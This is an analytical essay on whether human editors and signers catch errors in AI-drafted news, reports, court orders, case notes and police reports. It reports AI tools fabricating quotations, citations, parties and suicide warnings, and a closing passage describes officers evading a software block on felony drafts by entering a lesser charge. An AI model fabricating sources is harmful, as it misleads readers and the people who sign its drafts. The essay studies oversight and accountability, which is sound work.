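In CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, acknowledges that the chatbot sometimes invents things, most often in quotations, but says no errors have reached publication. Quotations are among the easiest things to check against notes. She said this about six weeks after the desk began work, and the newsroom could count only the errors somebody had noticed. Her account is good evidence that the reviewers catch some errors,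 but it doesn't show what share they catch.

Some of her colleagues are less satisfied. Four current and former journalists told Oremus and Nover that the growing reliance on AI had harmed quality and morale, and one said that AI-generated stories had minimal guardrails despite claims of thorough editing. Chris Quinn, the paper's editor, replied that a reporter and an editor review every story. Both sides could be right, because a reporter and an editor can review a story without either checking the notes.

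How often they do so probably depends on how much time they have. Quinn expects reporters in the three counties to file four stories a day, which leaves two hours for each in an eight-hour day, including the reporting. He estimates that the desk saves them about a day a week, but he wants them to spend it meeting mayors and police chiefs. That may well produce better journalism, but it doesn't give anyone more time to check a draft.

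### What newsrooms have measured

Newsquest, a British publisher of local papers, works faster still. According to AOP's *The AI-Assisted Reporter*, a promotional account of the project, more than 30 journalists refine AI drafts of press releases, planning applications and community news, producing 9,000 stories a month. With 30 journalists, that would be about 14 stories each per working day, or a little over half an hour per story. This is much longer than the 28 seconds that the Indian ophthalmologists spent on each answer, and it should be enough to compare a short article with a press release. But that comparison only shows whether the article repeats the release correctly, so it won't catch exaggerations in the release itself.

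The BBC has tested its software's accuracy more formally. Its Style Assist tool takes reports on local government by regional newspaper journalists and rewrites them in the BBC's house style, a job that takes a person around half an hour. A senior journalist then reviews the result for accuracy and clarity, and nothing is published without human approval, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025). The reviewer can check the draft against the reporter's finished article, which is an unusually convenient source. Cooper (2025) reports in *Accuracy, trust, and style* that independent assessors checked 2,400 of the software's sentences against the source material, but he gives no error rate. A test of the software's sentences also wouldn't show how many errors the senior journalist corrects.

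*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published measurement, which was made outside the newsrooms. The researchers used a commercial detector, Pangram, to classify 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in summer 2025. It labelled about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers then checked 100 articles labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human-written, and found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second.

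Russell and colleagues conclude that human revision often fails to correct AI's errors. The 41% shows that many newspapers published AI text containing errors, but nobody knows which of the articles had an editor, so it doesn't show that an editor looked for the errors first. The sample also leans towards articles that people changed least. The comparison excluded articles that Pangram labelled "mixed", which have both human and machine passages, so it probably missed drafts that an editor had half rewritten. Small local papers also use AI more than large ones, and they may make more mistakes even without it.

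An older study, *Developing Story* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024), was able to compare drafts with published articles by matching a public collection of chatbot conversations to articles from two news agencies. The median draft scored 0.62 against the published version on a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers interpret this as limited editing, but like edit distance, the score doesn't show whether the journalists changed the sentences that needed it.

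### An intern, an economics journalist and a loaded phrase

Reisjå and Løvlie (2026), in *The GenAI Catch-22*, interviewed nine people at four large Norwegian news organisations before and after the parliamentary election of September 2025, and asked which errors they had caught and missed. Five of them had worked on the quizzes that match voters with parties, which millions of Norwegians complete. All four organisations had planned to let AI answer voters' questions or tailor the quizzes to them, but shelved the idea, partly because the answers weren't accurate enough. Most of the quiz makers instead used AI behind the scenes.

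The broadcaster TV2 gave its quiz to a student intern because its political journalists had other work. She asked the software follow-up questions whenever something looked wrong, but not consistently when it looked right. She attributes four or five errors in the quiz to this inconsistency. Her method can miss errors because fluent text gives little sign of them. She told the researchers she would have preferred to do the work by hand if she had had time.

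The intern missed another error that a colleague caught. One AI-generated question contained the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument. When the intern sent the quiz round for feedback, an economics journalist recognised the phrase as loaded, and the intern removed it. Checking the party programmes might not have revealed the problem, because the phrase could appear in one of them and still be unfair in a neutral quiz. The journalist caught this error of framing because he or she knew how politicians use the phrase. Many of the editors in experiments on opinion and style let errors of framing through.

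The most experienced quiz maker, at the public broadcaster NRK, abandoned the tool. He found that it made errors, some of them serious, and that correcting them took longer than doing the work himself. He kept full control of the quiz, but he had more work to do without the tool, because NRK had already added parties and questions expecting AI to help.

Reisjå and Løvlie fear a vicious circle in which newsrooms rely on experts to catch AI's errors while giving juniors fewer chances to become experts. TV2's quiz supports part of this, since the broadcaster gave a job that required political knowledge to someone still learning. Ten months of interviews can't show whether expertise is declining. A more immediate concern is that second readers may not be independent. The quiz maker at the tabloid *Dagbladet* said colleagues had checked his quiz, but he didn't know whether they had used AI. If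 they had used the same tool, it could have repeated its own mistake.

Even an independent colleague may check only what the draft contains. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) found that journalists verify what AI returns but don't check for relevant sources it failed to retrieve. For example, an article may quote three people accurately but leave out a fourth who disagrees with them.

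### What happened at Politico?

Politico published AI-generated text that no journalist had edited. Its journalists' union contract, ratified in 2024, already required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect jobs. The contract also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

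The dispute concerned two tools. Live Summaries posted machine-written accounts of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. Capitol AI Report-Builder produced 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers that cited Politico's journalists. The union first filed grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour on 26 November 2025.

According to the union's account of the arbitration decision, *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (NewsGuild, 2025), POLITICO management had not given notice, bargained, or provided oversight. The AI summaries bypassed the normal publishing system and stayed online uncorrected despite factual errors and missing context. The AI subscriber reports contained "glaring errors" and had no editorial review.

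Management argued that the newsroom's rules didn't apply. AI CERTs, a training company that covered the case, reports that executives called the tools product experiments, designed by engineers and not editors, and argued that speed outweighed occasional inaccuracies. According to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, which is openly hostile to management, a deputy editor-in-chief argued that AI can't and shouldn't be held to journalists' ethical standards. The arbitrator decided that capturing a live event and publishing a summary of it is newsgathering, whichever department runs the software. A publisher can reasonably test a rough product on readers who know it is rough, but these summaries appeared in a prime position on a news site's homepage.

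Ponsford (2025) reports in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* that, after the ruling, Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision but that the company had to adapt quickly. In 2026, Politico agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

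Nobody edited these texts, so none of this shows that editing fails. If anything, the errors show what an editor would have had to catch. The case also offers only limited guidance on how much review a contract or law should require, because the arbitrator, like the regulators who fined Uber, didn't have to judge a token review.

Bloomberg's case is less clear-cut. In January 2025 it began putting AI-generated summaries at the top of its articles, and by late March it had corrected at least three dozen, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article about car tariffs was correct, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. The company responded that 99% of its summaries met its standards and that journalists had "full control" before and after publication (The Washington Times, 2025). But Bloomberg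 staff said in *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) that they couldn't stop the tool from publishing errors. If they are right, they could limit the damage by taking a summary down after readers had seen it, but they couldn't control its release.

### A reading list with four chances to catch it

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed a summer supplement that recommended nonexistent novels under real authors' names, such as *Nightshade Market* by Min Jin Lee. More than half of the books on the list were fake, according to Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*. Unlike Politico's summaries, the list had a human writer, who submitted it as finished work. It then passed through a syndicator (a company that sells ready-made features to newspapers) before reaching the two papers.

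The writer, a freelancer named Marco Buscaglia, had asked ChatGPT for recommendations and didn't check them. He told Beres and Warzel (2025, *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*) that he usually checks his sources. The syndicator, King Features, apparently accepted his first draft without substantive changes. It had a strict policy against using AI to create material, and said Buscaglia hadn't disclosed that he had used it. Bauder couldn't establish who at King Features was responsible for editing his work.

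Neither newspaper supplied the missing review. The *Inquirer*'s publisher said that its newsroom did not help produce syndicated features. According to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for the *Sun-Times*' owner said that nobody there had reviewed the supplement, because they had wrongly assumed that King Features had an editorial process. The owner has since decided to require its own review.

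Buscaglia skipped the first check, the second seems to have been a formality, and the newspapers never made one. This differs from the experiment in which physicians read faulty drafts and missed most of the errors. Searching for a book title takes no special knowledge, and anyone who had searched for a few of these would have found the problem within minutes.

The case also shows why extra reviewers can add little. If later reviewers approve a text because they believe someone has already checked it, every error the first person missed remains. Readers presumably took the papers' logos on the cover as a sign that someone had checked the text.

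Buscaglia's working conditions probably made careful checking less likely. He did his freelance work late at night after a day job, and told Beres and Warzel that he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. At that rate, a freelancer who verifies everything earns very little per hour.

### Invented references in a government report

Deloitte had much more time and money. In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consultancy to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books and an article that don't exist. It also contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

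Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which commissioned the report, explain how this happened. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used it to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case "for formatting purposes", tasks it described as related to publishing. Contrary to its own policy, Deloitte didn't tell the department about these uses.

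The work may have gone unchecked because it was called formatting. An author who uses software to tidy footnotes doesn't expect it to add content, just as the student who asked a model to correct an essay's grammar wouldn't expect it to reverse the argument. But a citation is a factual claim that a source exists and supports the text, so software that completes a citation is adding a claim. Reviewers at Deloitte and the department had five chances to look up one of the invented books, which appeared on five different pages.

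Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* credits an outsider, the University of Sydney academic Christopher Rudge, with identifying the errors. The department heard about them from a journalist on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. It demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587, a little over a fifth of the contract's value, and Deloitte agreed to pay. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Having a review procedure therefore didn't keep the errors out of the report.

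Deloitte corrected the citations, revised the summary of the court case and maintained that the changes did not affect its findings. That is plausible if the findings rested on the computer code and the rules it was supposed to implement. But if sources can be removed without affecting a conclusion, the conclusion wasn't based on them, and readers who took them as support were misled.

The report also cited a real author, Terry Carney, and the right issue of a journal, but gave the article the wrong title. According to the journalist's enquiry, the report used the article to justify a point about system design, although the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare payments. A reviewer could find the wrong title by searching for it, but would have to read the article to discover that it didn't support the point. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) nevertheless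 describes the update on its website as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes, and doesn't mention the revised summary of the court case.

### Case notes in social work

Many researchers can check a published report's references, but very few people see a social worker's case notes. British social workers increasingly use software that transcribes their conversations with people in care and drafts documents from the transcripts. According to the charity CARE (2026), 85 local authorities use such tools. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists similar government projects for the justice system, hospital discharge summaries and council meetings.

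The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Scribe and prejudice?*, its study of the social work tools, in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities and senior staff who buy and evaluate the software, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). CASCAIDr (2026), a British community interest company, notes that the interviews took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025.

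Social workers reported spending less time on administration, and some said the tools improved their relationships with the people they support, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*. A social worker who isn't taking notes can presumably pay closer attention to the conversation, which should also help them check the draft.

The study, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, found that social workers accept full responsibility for the documents but differ significantly on how accurate the tools are and what a "human in the loop" should do. One social worker might think it enough to read the draft for anything odd, while another might compare it with the transcript, and both would sign the same kind of note.

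CARE describes official records that wrongly warned of suicidal thoughts. A social worker who was in the conversation should recognise the invented warning immediately if she reads the draft carefully. If she misses it, the next professional may treat the person as a suicide risk, and the person may not know why. If the draft instead left out a real mention of suicidal thoughts, the error would be at least as dangerous and harder to notice.

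The study consists of interviews, so it can't show how often social workers catch errors. Councils could measure this themselves, but Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that assessments of the tools put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people. If a council measures only the time saved, social workers who skip the check will appear to perform best. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* for regulation, testing and guidance so that councils can keep the benefits without taking this risk.

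### Who could have stopped the errors?

The settings differ in who could consult the source record, how much time editors had, and who could refuse to release the text. The last column below is partly inference, because few of these organisations have said publicly who may reject a draft.

| Text | Source record | Time to check | Who could hold the text back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland story | Reporter's notes, which both reviewers have | Limited by a target of four stories a day | Reporter and desk editor |
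| TV2's quiz | Party programmes | Too little, by the intern's account | Intern and her editors |
| Summer reading list | Any library or bookshop catalogue | Late evenings, for low pay | Writer, syndicator and both newspapers |
| Deloitte's report | Published books, articles and court judgments | About six months for the whole project | Deloitte and the department |
| Social work note | The conversation and its transcript | Scarce, as social care is short of resources | Social worker |
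| Politico's summaries | The live event | Nobody was assigned to check | No editor before publication |

The reading list and Deloitte's report are the most striking failures. In both cases, the people responsible could consult the sources and had the authority to stop the text, and Deloitte also had months to do so, but nobody saw it as their job to look up the references. Both cases are therefore strong evidence that organisations accept formal review in place of actual checking, but weak evidence that people can't catch a machine's errors when they try. The economics journalist at TV2, who knew the subject and had been asked for an opinion, caught a subtler error than any in the reading list or Deloitte's report.

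These cases also can't show how often editing fails, because successful editing doesn't make the news. Newsquest's 9,000 stories a month add up to 108,000 a year. If 5% of the drafts contained a serious error and journalists caught nine in ten of them, they would correct 4,860 drafts and publish 540 stories with errors. If one of those 540 caused a scandal, the public would hear about that error but not about the 4,860 corrected drafts.

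The kinds of failure that become known are also unrepresentative. A reader can quickly prove that a novel doesn't exist, so invented books and articles make good news stories. It is much harder to show that an article about a council meeting missed the most important decision, and the people who would notice may never read it. Public scandals therefore probably overstate how often editors miss errors in general, while understating how often they miss omissions. Successes are even harder to find. The economics journalist's correction became public only because two researchers asked an intern how she had made a quiz.

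## Who answers for a signed text that a machine drafted?

Deloitte repaid part of its fee for a report with invented references, even though software had invented them. Institutions have long held signers responsible for words that somebody else wrote. Judges sign opinions that law clerks drafted, ministers sign letters that civil servants wrote, and chief executives sign annual reports that they couldn't have written alone. This history is probably the best defence of post-editing, because it is hard to see why a doctor shouldn't sign a machine's draft if a judge may sign a clerk's.

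### When does someone else's draft become the signer's own?

English courts have treated a civil servant's decision as the minister's own since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* in 1943. The court reasoned that no minister could personally take every decision in a department, but that the minister had to answer to Parliament, including for giving an important matter to an official too junior to handle it. Similarly, American law has required the chief executive of a listed company since 2002 to certify that he or she has reviewed the annual report and is responsible for the controls behind it. Ministers and executives therefore answer for how they arranged the drafting as well as for the text.

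Courts have examined the question most closely in cases where a judge copied from one side's lawyers, who are riskier to copy from than a clerk because they want to win. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). A schoolteacher had applied to run a North Carolina city's recreation programmes and lost to a man. After a trial, the judge issued a short memorandum finding that the city had rejected her because of her sex. The judge then asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings, let the city object to them at length, and issued a final version.

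An appeals court scrutinised the case especially closely because the judge had worked from a draft of the findings by the winning side's lawyer, and it reversed the judge's decision. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the decision. It held that findings are the judge's own even if the judge adopts them word for word, and that a higher court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous. The Court criticised verbatim copying, since lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But this judge had decided the case before the lawyer wrote the draft, set the framework for it and heard the other side, and the final findings differed considerably from the lawyer's version.

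The copying was far more extensive in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). A boy had suffered brain damage at birth, and he and his mother sued the hospital and the staff who had treated her. The trial judge found five defendants liable and awarded $4 million. He had copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs (87%) from the plaintiffs' closing submissions without acknowledgment. An appeals court ordered a new trial because it wasn't satisfied that the judge had reached his own conclusions.

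The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. It asked whether a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would conclude that the judge had failed to put his mind to the issues and decide them independently and impartially. Courts presume that judges do their duty, so anyone challenging a judgment needs cogent evidence that the judge did not, and copying alone isn't enough. This judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' key arguments and stated his final conclusions in his own words, so the presumption held.

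The Canadian judges then turned to the merits and set aside the findings against four of the five defendants. The trial judge had blamed a nurse for reacting too slowly to signs that the mother's uterus had ruptured. But according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2013), no staffed operating room was free in time to prevent the injury, however fast she had reacted. *What They Said* (2013), a post on the Canadian law blog Double Aspect, suggests the copying may have contributed to such errors. If so, the trial judge passed the legal test of independence but failed the test for tracking, because he kept parts of a draft that were wrong.

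Courts don't tolerate all copying. ABlawg (2012), another Canadian law blog, describes judgments that consisted of excerpts from both sides' written arguments. The Alberta Court of Appeal sent those cases back for a new hearing, presumably because pasting two opposing arguments doesn't explain why one of them won. A reader's comment on Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013) quotes Sir Stephen Sedley, an English appeal judge, who thought that reasons exist mainly to tell the losing side why it lost, and that computers had made copying "seductively easy".

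### Is a model like an aide?

A traditional objection to the comparison is that an aide has read the file. This was strong when chatbots wrote from memory, but current models can read thousands of pages and search legal databases if an office gives them access. Whether the drafter has read the file now depends mostly on how the office sets up the software.

Another objection is that a signer can question an aide. A judge can ask a clerk why the draft ignores the second witness, and the clerk may admit to having been unsure about her. A current model will also answer such a question, and can often point to the page it relied on. Its answer is newly generated and may not describe what led to the draft, but clerks also rationalise. In both cases the judge is safest checking the page itself. The difference between aide and model has therefore narrowed, although being able to question either one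 only helps a signer who thinks to ask.

A clerk and a model still differ in accountability. A clerk who invents a witness may lose a job and a reputation, and knows this while writing, whereas a model has neither to lose. The company that sells the model has a reputation to lose, but it may have thousands of customers and a contract that limits its liability to each of them.

Signers also learn over months which mistakes a particular clerk makes, but a vendor can replace a model overnight. If the new version tends to leave out a certain kind of fact, it will do so in every office that uses it. However, an institution can test a model on a thousand old cases before using it, which it can't do with a new clerk. A few clerks can write only so many drafts a week, which gives the judge some chance of reading them all, but software has no such limit.

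The comparison also makes the old practice look better than it was. A minister who signs forty letters in ten minutes doesn't control what they say. The letters are mostly right because a civil servant knew the subject and took care. People can therefore answer for a text without controlling it, and the history gives little reason to think that a signature will keep out a machine's errors. Much depends on whether a careful aide still handles the draft before it reaches the signer. Even then, the signer may assume that the aide wrote or checked the draft when the aide did neither.

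### Two federal judges withdraw their rulings

Both risks became real in the summer of 2025. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against CorMedix, a drug company. He withdrew the decision in July after a company lawyer pointed out misattributed quotations and other errors. Neals wrote in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the decision's release was a "human error". A corrected opinion in late August reached the same result, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The invented material may never have mattered to him, or he may have been reluctant to abandon his first answer.

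The other order came from Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi, who on 20 July temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. An appeals court later found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that don't appear in it, and relied on declarations from four people who may not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help with the draft, and that his chambers had published an early version without the usual checks. He called the cause "a lapse in human oversight".

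By the judges' own accounts, nobody had properly reviewed either text, so these rulings are weak evidence about how much careful editing can catch. The corrected Mississippi order is better evidence, because the state's lawyers had already complained about the errors and Wingate's chambers had every reason to check the whole text. Robinson reports that the corrected version still cited an appeals court case that doesn't exist. Whoever revised the order may have fixed the errors on the state's list and not looked for others.

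In October 2026 the appeals court overturned a later injunction by Wingate in the same case and gave the case to another judge. The majority noted that he had removed the invented facts without explaining why his order should stand without them, as quoted at length in the National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026). The majority also objected to his legal reasoning and suggested sarcastically that his "AI agent" might be to blame. The court imposed no sanction on him.

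An invented witness in an order could rebut the presumption that the judge considered the case, because anyone who compared the order with the record would have noticed the invention. A judge who signs a machine's draft without reading it leaves no such evidence if the draft happens to contain no conspicuous inventions. In a speech included in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Chuck Grassley pointed out that both cases involved parties with the money and legal talent to object. He feared that the truth might never have emerged if a poor or unrepresented litigant had received such an order.

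Both judges changed their procedures. Neals put his ban on AI in writing; before, he had only told staff about it in person. The intern had already ignored that ban and a law school's policy, so writing it down may not help much. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft independently, and staff attach a printed copy of every case it cites. Wingate's change seems more useful because a nonexistent case can't be printed and the judge receives part of the source record along with the draft.

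Eleven days after the Mississippi order, the federal courts' administrators sent judges and staff interim guidance on AI. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance recommends that users independently verify all AI output. It holds both users and anyone who approved the use of AI accountable for AI-assisted work.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Lawyers in American federal courts sign under a more exact rule. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, that:

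- the filing has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it;
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are likely to after further investigation.

A lawyer's signature therefore covers both the checking and the content of a brief, whereas a police officer's acknowledgement may cover only the officer's recollection. On a plain reading, a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it has certified something false even if every citation is correct, though an opponent could rarely discover this.

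A case in Aberdeen, Mississippi, shows that lawyers can sign a filing without reading it. *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (Blaze News, 2026) reports that lawyers on both sides of a dispute about legal fees filed documents with invented citations. On each side, one lawyer had used AI without verifying the results, and a second had signed without reviewing the filing. The judge, Sharion Aycock, compared the lawyers who signed without reviewing to a rubber stamp. The sanctions included fines of $1,000 to $3,500 and a two-year ban from practising in the district.

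Penalties vary widely. A federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance case in Massachusetts and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Rips DOJ Goons Over Embarrassing Blunder* reports that when the US Justice Department cited a nonexistent case in an immigration matter, the judge rebuked the department but imposed no sanction. Earlier the same year, a veteran federal prosecutor lost his job over a brief with invented quotations.

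Nobody keeps an official national count of these cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts said in October 2025 that it knew of them only anecdotally. The best-known unofficial list, kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, included more than 500 court decisions worldwide by the end of 2025. Judges have continued to impose sanctions throughout 2026. Even a complete list couldn't show how often signers fail, and neither can newsroom scandals.

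### The moral crumple zone

The lawyers in Aberdeen could have looked up their citations in minutes, so it seems fair to blame them. Blame is less fair when the signer had little chance of preventing the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the companies behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Early accounts blamed the operators, although a control panel light had misled them into thinking a valve was closed.

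Suppose a doctor signs an AI-drafted note that omits her patient's weight loss, and another doctor diagnoses cancer a year later. Only the first doctor's name is on the note, but the vendor designed how the software selects what to include, and the hospital chose the product, decided how long to keep recordings, and set her timetable. If she writes 20 notes a day and needs three minutes to check each one properly, checking takes an hour. The hospital may already have filled that hour with extra appointments, reasoning that the software saves time.

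But the doctor has more control than Elish's operators, because she heard the patient and can usually discard the draft and write the note herself. If she signed without reading, much of the blame is hers. If she read the draft carefully but the hospital had already deleted the recording, blaming her will do little to prevent the next omission. Whoever assigns the blame therefore has to find out what she could have checked.

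Professional bodies disagree about how to share the liability. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license American doctors, said in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to what it produces. The American Medical Association wants an institution to bear the liability if it requires doctors to use a system and thereby prevents them from reducing the risk. The association also wants developers to accept liability for failures of autonomous systems. That may not cover drafted notes, because a vendor can argue that a system isn't autonomous if a doctor signs everything it writes.

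A patient can often sue the hospital as the doctor's employer, so the doctor may not pay the compensation alone, but the doctor can still lose her licence or reputation. The vendor may be better protected. The legal scholars Michelle Mello and Neel Guha warned in 2024 that developers' contracts can shift liability to the hospitals that buy their products, and advised hospitals to negotiate the terms.

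European law is moving towards holding vendors liable. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a directive that extends strict product liability to software. A patient injured by a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was careless, and the maker can't reduce what it owes her because a doctor also made a mistake. This removes much of the protection that a moral crumple zone gives a company. But the patient still has to show that the product was defective, and courts haven't settled whether a single omission makes it defective when the vendor told doctors to check every draft.

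### Does personal liability make people check?

The best argument for holding the signer firmly responsible is that she is the last person who can stop a wrong text. If she expects the hospital or the vendor to pay for her mistakes, she has less reason to look for them. A strict rule is also simple, and it prevents everyone involved from shifting the blame.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people look harder when they expect to answer for what they find. In a study published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than others. However, the participants weren't editing text, and having to justify oneself to a researcher is much milder than facing a lawsuit.

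The threat of punishment doesn't deter everyone. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* describes a New York lawyer who filed a motion with invented citations. When the judge demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, as did a brief he submitted days before the hearing. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the client, whose interests the lawyer's signature was supposed to protect, lost the case without a decision on its merits. This is only one case, though, so it is weak evidence about lawyers in general.

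Liability probably works best for errors that somebody is likely to discover. Suppose opposing lawyers catch half of all invented citations, and each one caught costs the signer $3,000. An invented citation then costs the signer $1,500 on average. If only one omission in 1,000 from a patient's note leads to a claim, even a $100,000 penalty averages $100 per omission. The doctor therefore has less financial reason to look for omissions than a lawyer signing a brief has to check citations, although omissions are harder to find and may do more harm. Raising the doctor's penalty could have side effects, such as notes full of defensive qualifications.

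However much a signer fears liability, she can't check a draft against a recording that the hospital has deleted or that she has no time to hear. Only the institution can keep recordings and give signers time to check them, so it needs a reason to do both. Rule 11 gives law firms such a reason by making a firm jointly responsible, except in unusual circumstances, when one of its lawyers breaks the rule. A lawyer who signs an unread brief is still responsible for it, but a firm that leaves its lawyers no time to read may also have to pay.

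## How can an institution tell whether a text was reviewed?

A law firm that may have to pay for an unread brief needs to know which briefs its lawyers have read. A hospital that relies on doctors to correct drafted notes has the same problem. Neither can watch people read, so both depend on traces such as signatures, counts of changes and time logs. Several of these can prove that nobody reviewed a text properly, but it is much harder to prove that somebody did.

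### Signatures and edit counts

A signature is the easiest evidence of review to collect. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the log keeps the full text of the acknowledgement an officer signs. This record shows who accepted responsibility and what they claimed to have done, but it can't show that the claim is true, because a person can type their name without reading the text.

Edit distance is a misleading measure of review, though it looks more objective. It gives a score of zero to the translator who checked every clause and a high score to the press officer who checked no figures. It also counts a corrected dose the same as a corrected typo. *MindCopilot* (2026) proposes a measure that gives more weight to changes to facts than to trivial ones. That would help to rank edits, but someone who carefully read a correct draft and changed nothing would still score zero.

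Much of the editing in clinics is reorganisation. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often shortened, moved or removed details of a patient's social history, which can produce a large edit distance without any fact-checking. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to 248 drafted notes and deleted only 2,274, and the median note lost no words. The drafts may have contained few errors, or the doctors may have added their own findings and barely read the rest.

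Setting a target for edits makes the edit count even less informative. Axon lets departments require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of a draft's words before they can submit it. Moving or deleting words counts as a change. With a 10% target and a 600-word draft, an officer could meet the target by moving the last paragraph up, or by deleting 60 words about what a witness said, which would leave an omission in the report. An officer who replays the whole recording and finds only a misspelt surname would still have to change 59 words that were fine. The rule also gives officers credit for filling in the draft's bracketed gaps, which is useful, but a department could require that directly.

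Edit counts are better as a reason to look further than as proof of whether a text was reviewed. Clinicians' edit rates vary widely for innocent reasons, so a doctor who changes almost nothing in 500 notes may be careless or may have an easy specialty. Somebody would have to compare a few of those notes with the recordings to find out.

### Forty seconds, or three minutes

A 600-word draft takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, roughly the speed assumed in the emergency department study. If a log records that an officer had the draft open for 40 seconds, he didn't read it through, because he would have had to read 900 words a minute. But the log has to cover all the time he could see the text. Draft One shows officers a preview before they insert the draft into the report, and a log that started at insertion would miss any reading they did in the preview.

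Suppose the log instead shows three minutes. The officer had time to read the draft once, with half a minute to spare. If the recording lasts 15 minutes, he can't have listened to all of it, since even at double speed that takes seven and a half minutes. He might have looked up one doubtful name in the transcript, or he might have checked nothing. A log of 20 minutes wouldn't prove he checked the draft either, because he could have left the window open while he took a phone call.

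Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of what checking time buys. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find. With κ at five minutes, the officer's spare half minute gives him about a 10% chance of finding the error, and 15 minutes of checking would give him 95%. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that he spends the time searching.

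The same model explains why a manager can't tell from falling review times alone whether more errors are getting through. If new software makes a tenth as many errors, a well-informed editor can spend about 11.5 minutes less on checking and let through no more errors than before, as long as errors remain common enough to be worth looking for. An editor who wrongly believes that the software has improved will also speed up, but will miss more errors.

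### Access logs and retained drafts

A log of what the editor opened is more useful than a record of how long the editor spent. If a doctor never opened the recording, she can't have checked the note against it. Sometimes the permission settings are enough to show that an editor couldn't have checked. When a police department creates a new user role in Axon's system, people in that role can, by default, read transcripts and generate drafts but not play the footage. Unless an administrator changes the setting, those officers can't check the transcript against the footage.

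Logs can also expose evasion. Axon's log records the incident type and charge level that an officer enters with each request, so a supervisor can see whether the software blocked a draft for a felony and the officer then obtained one by entering a lesser charge.

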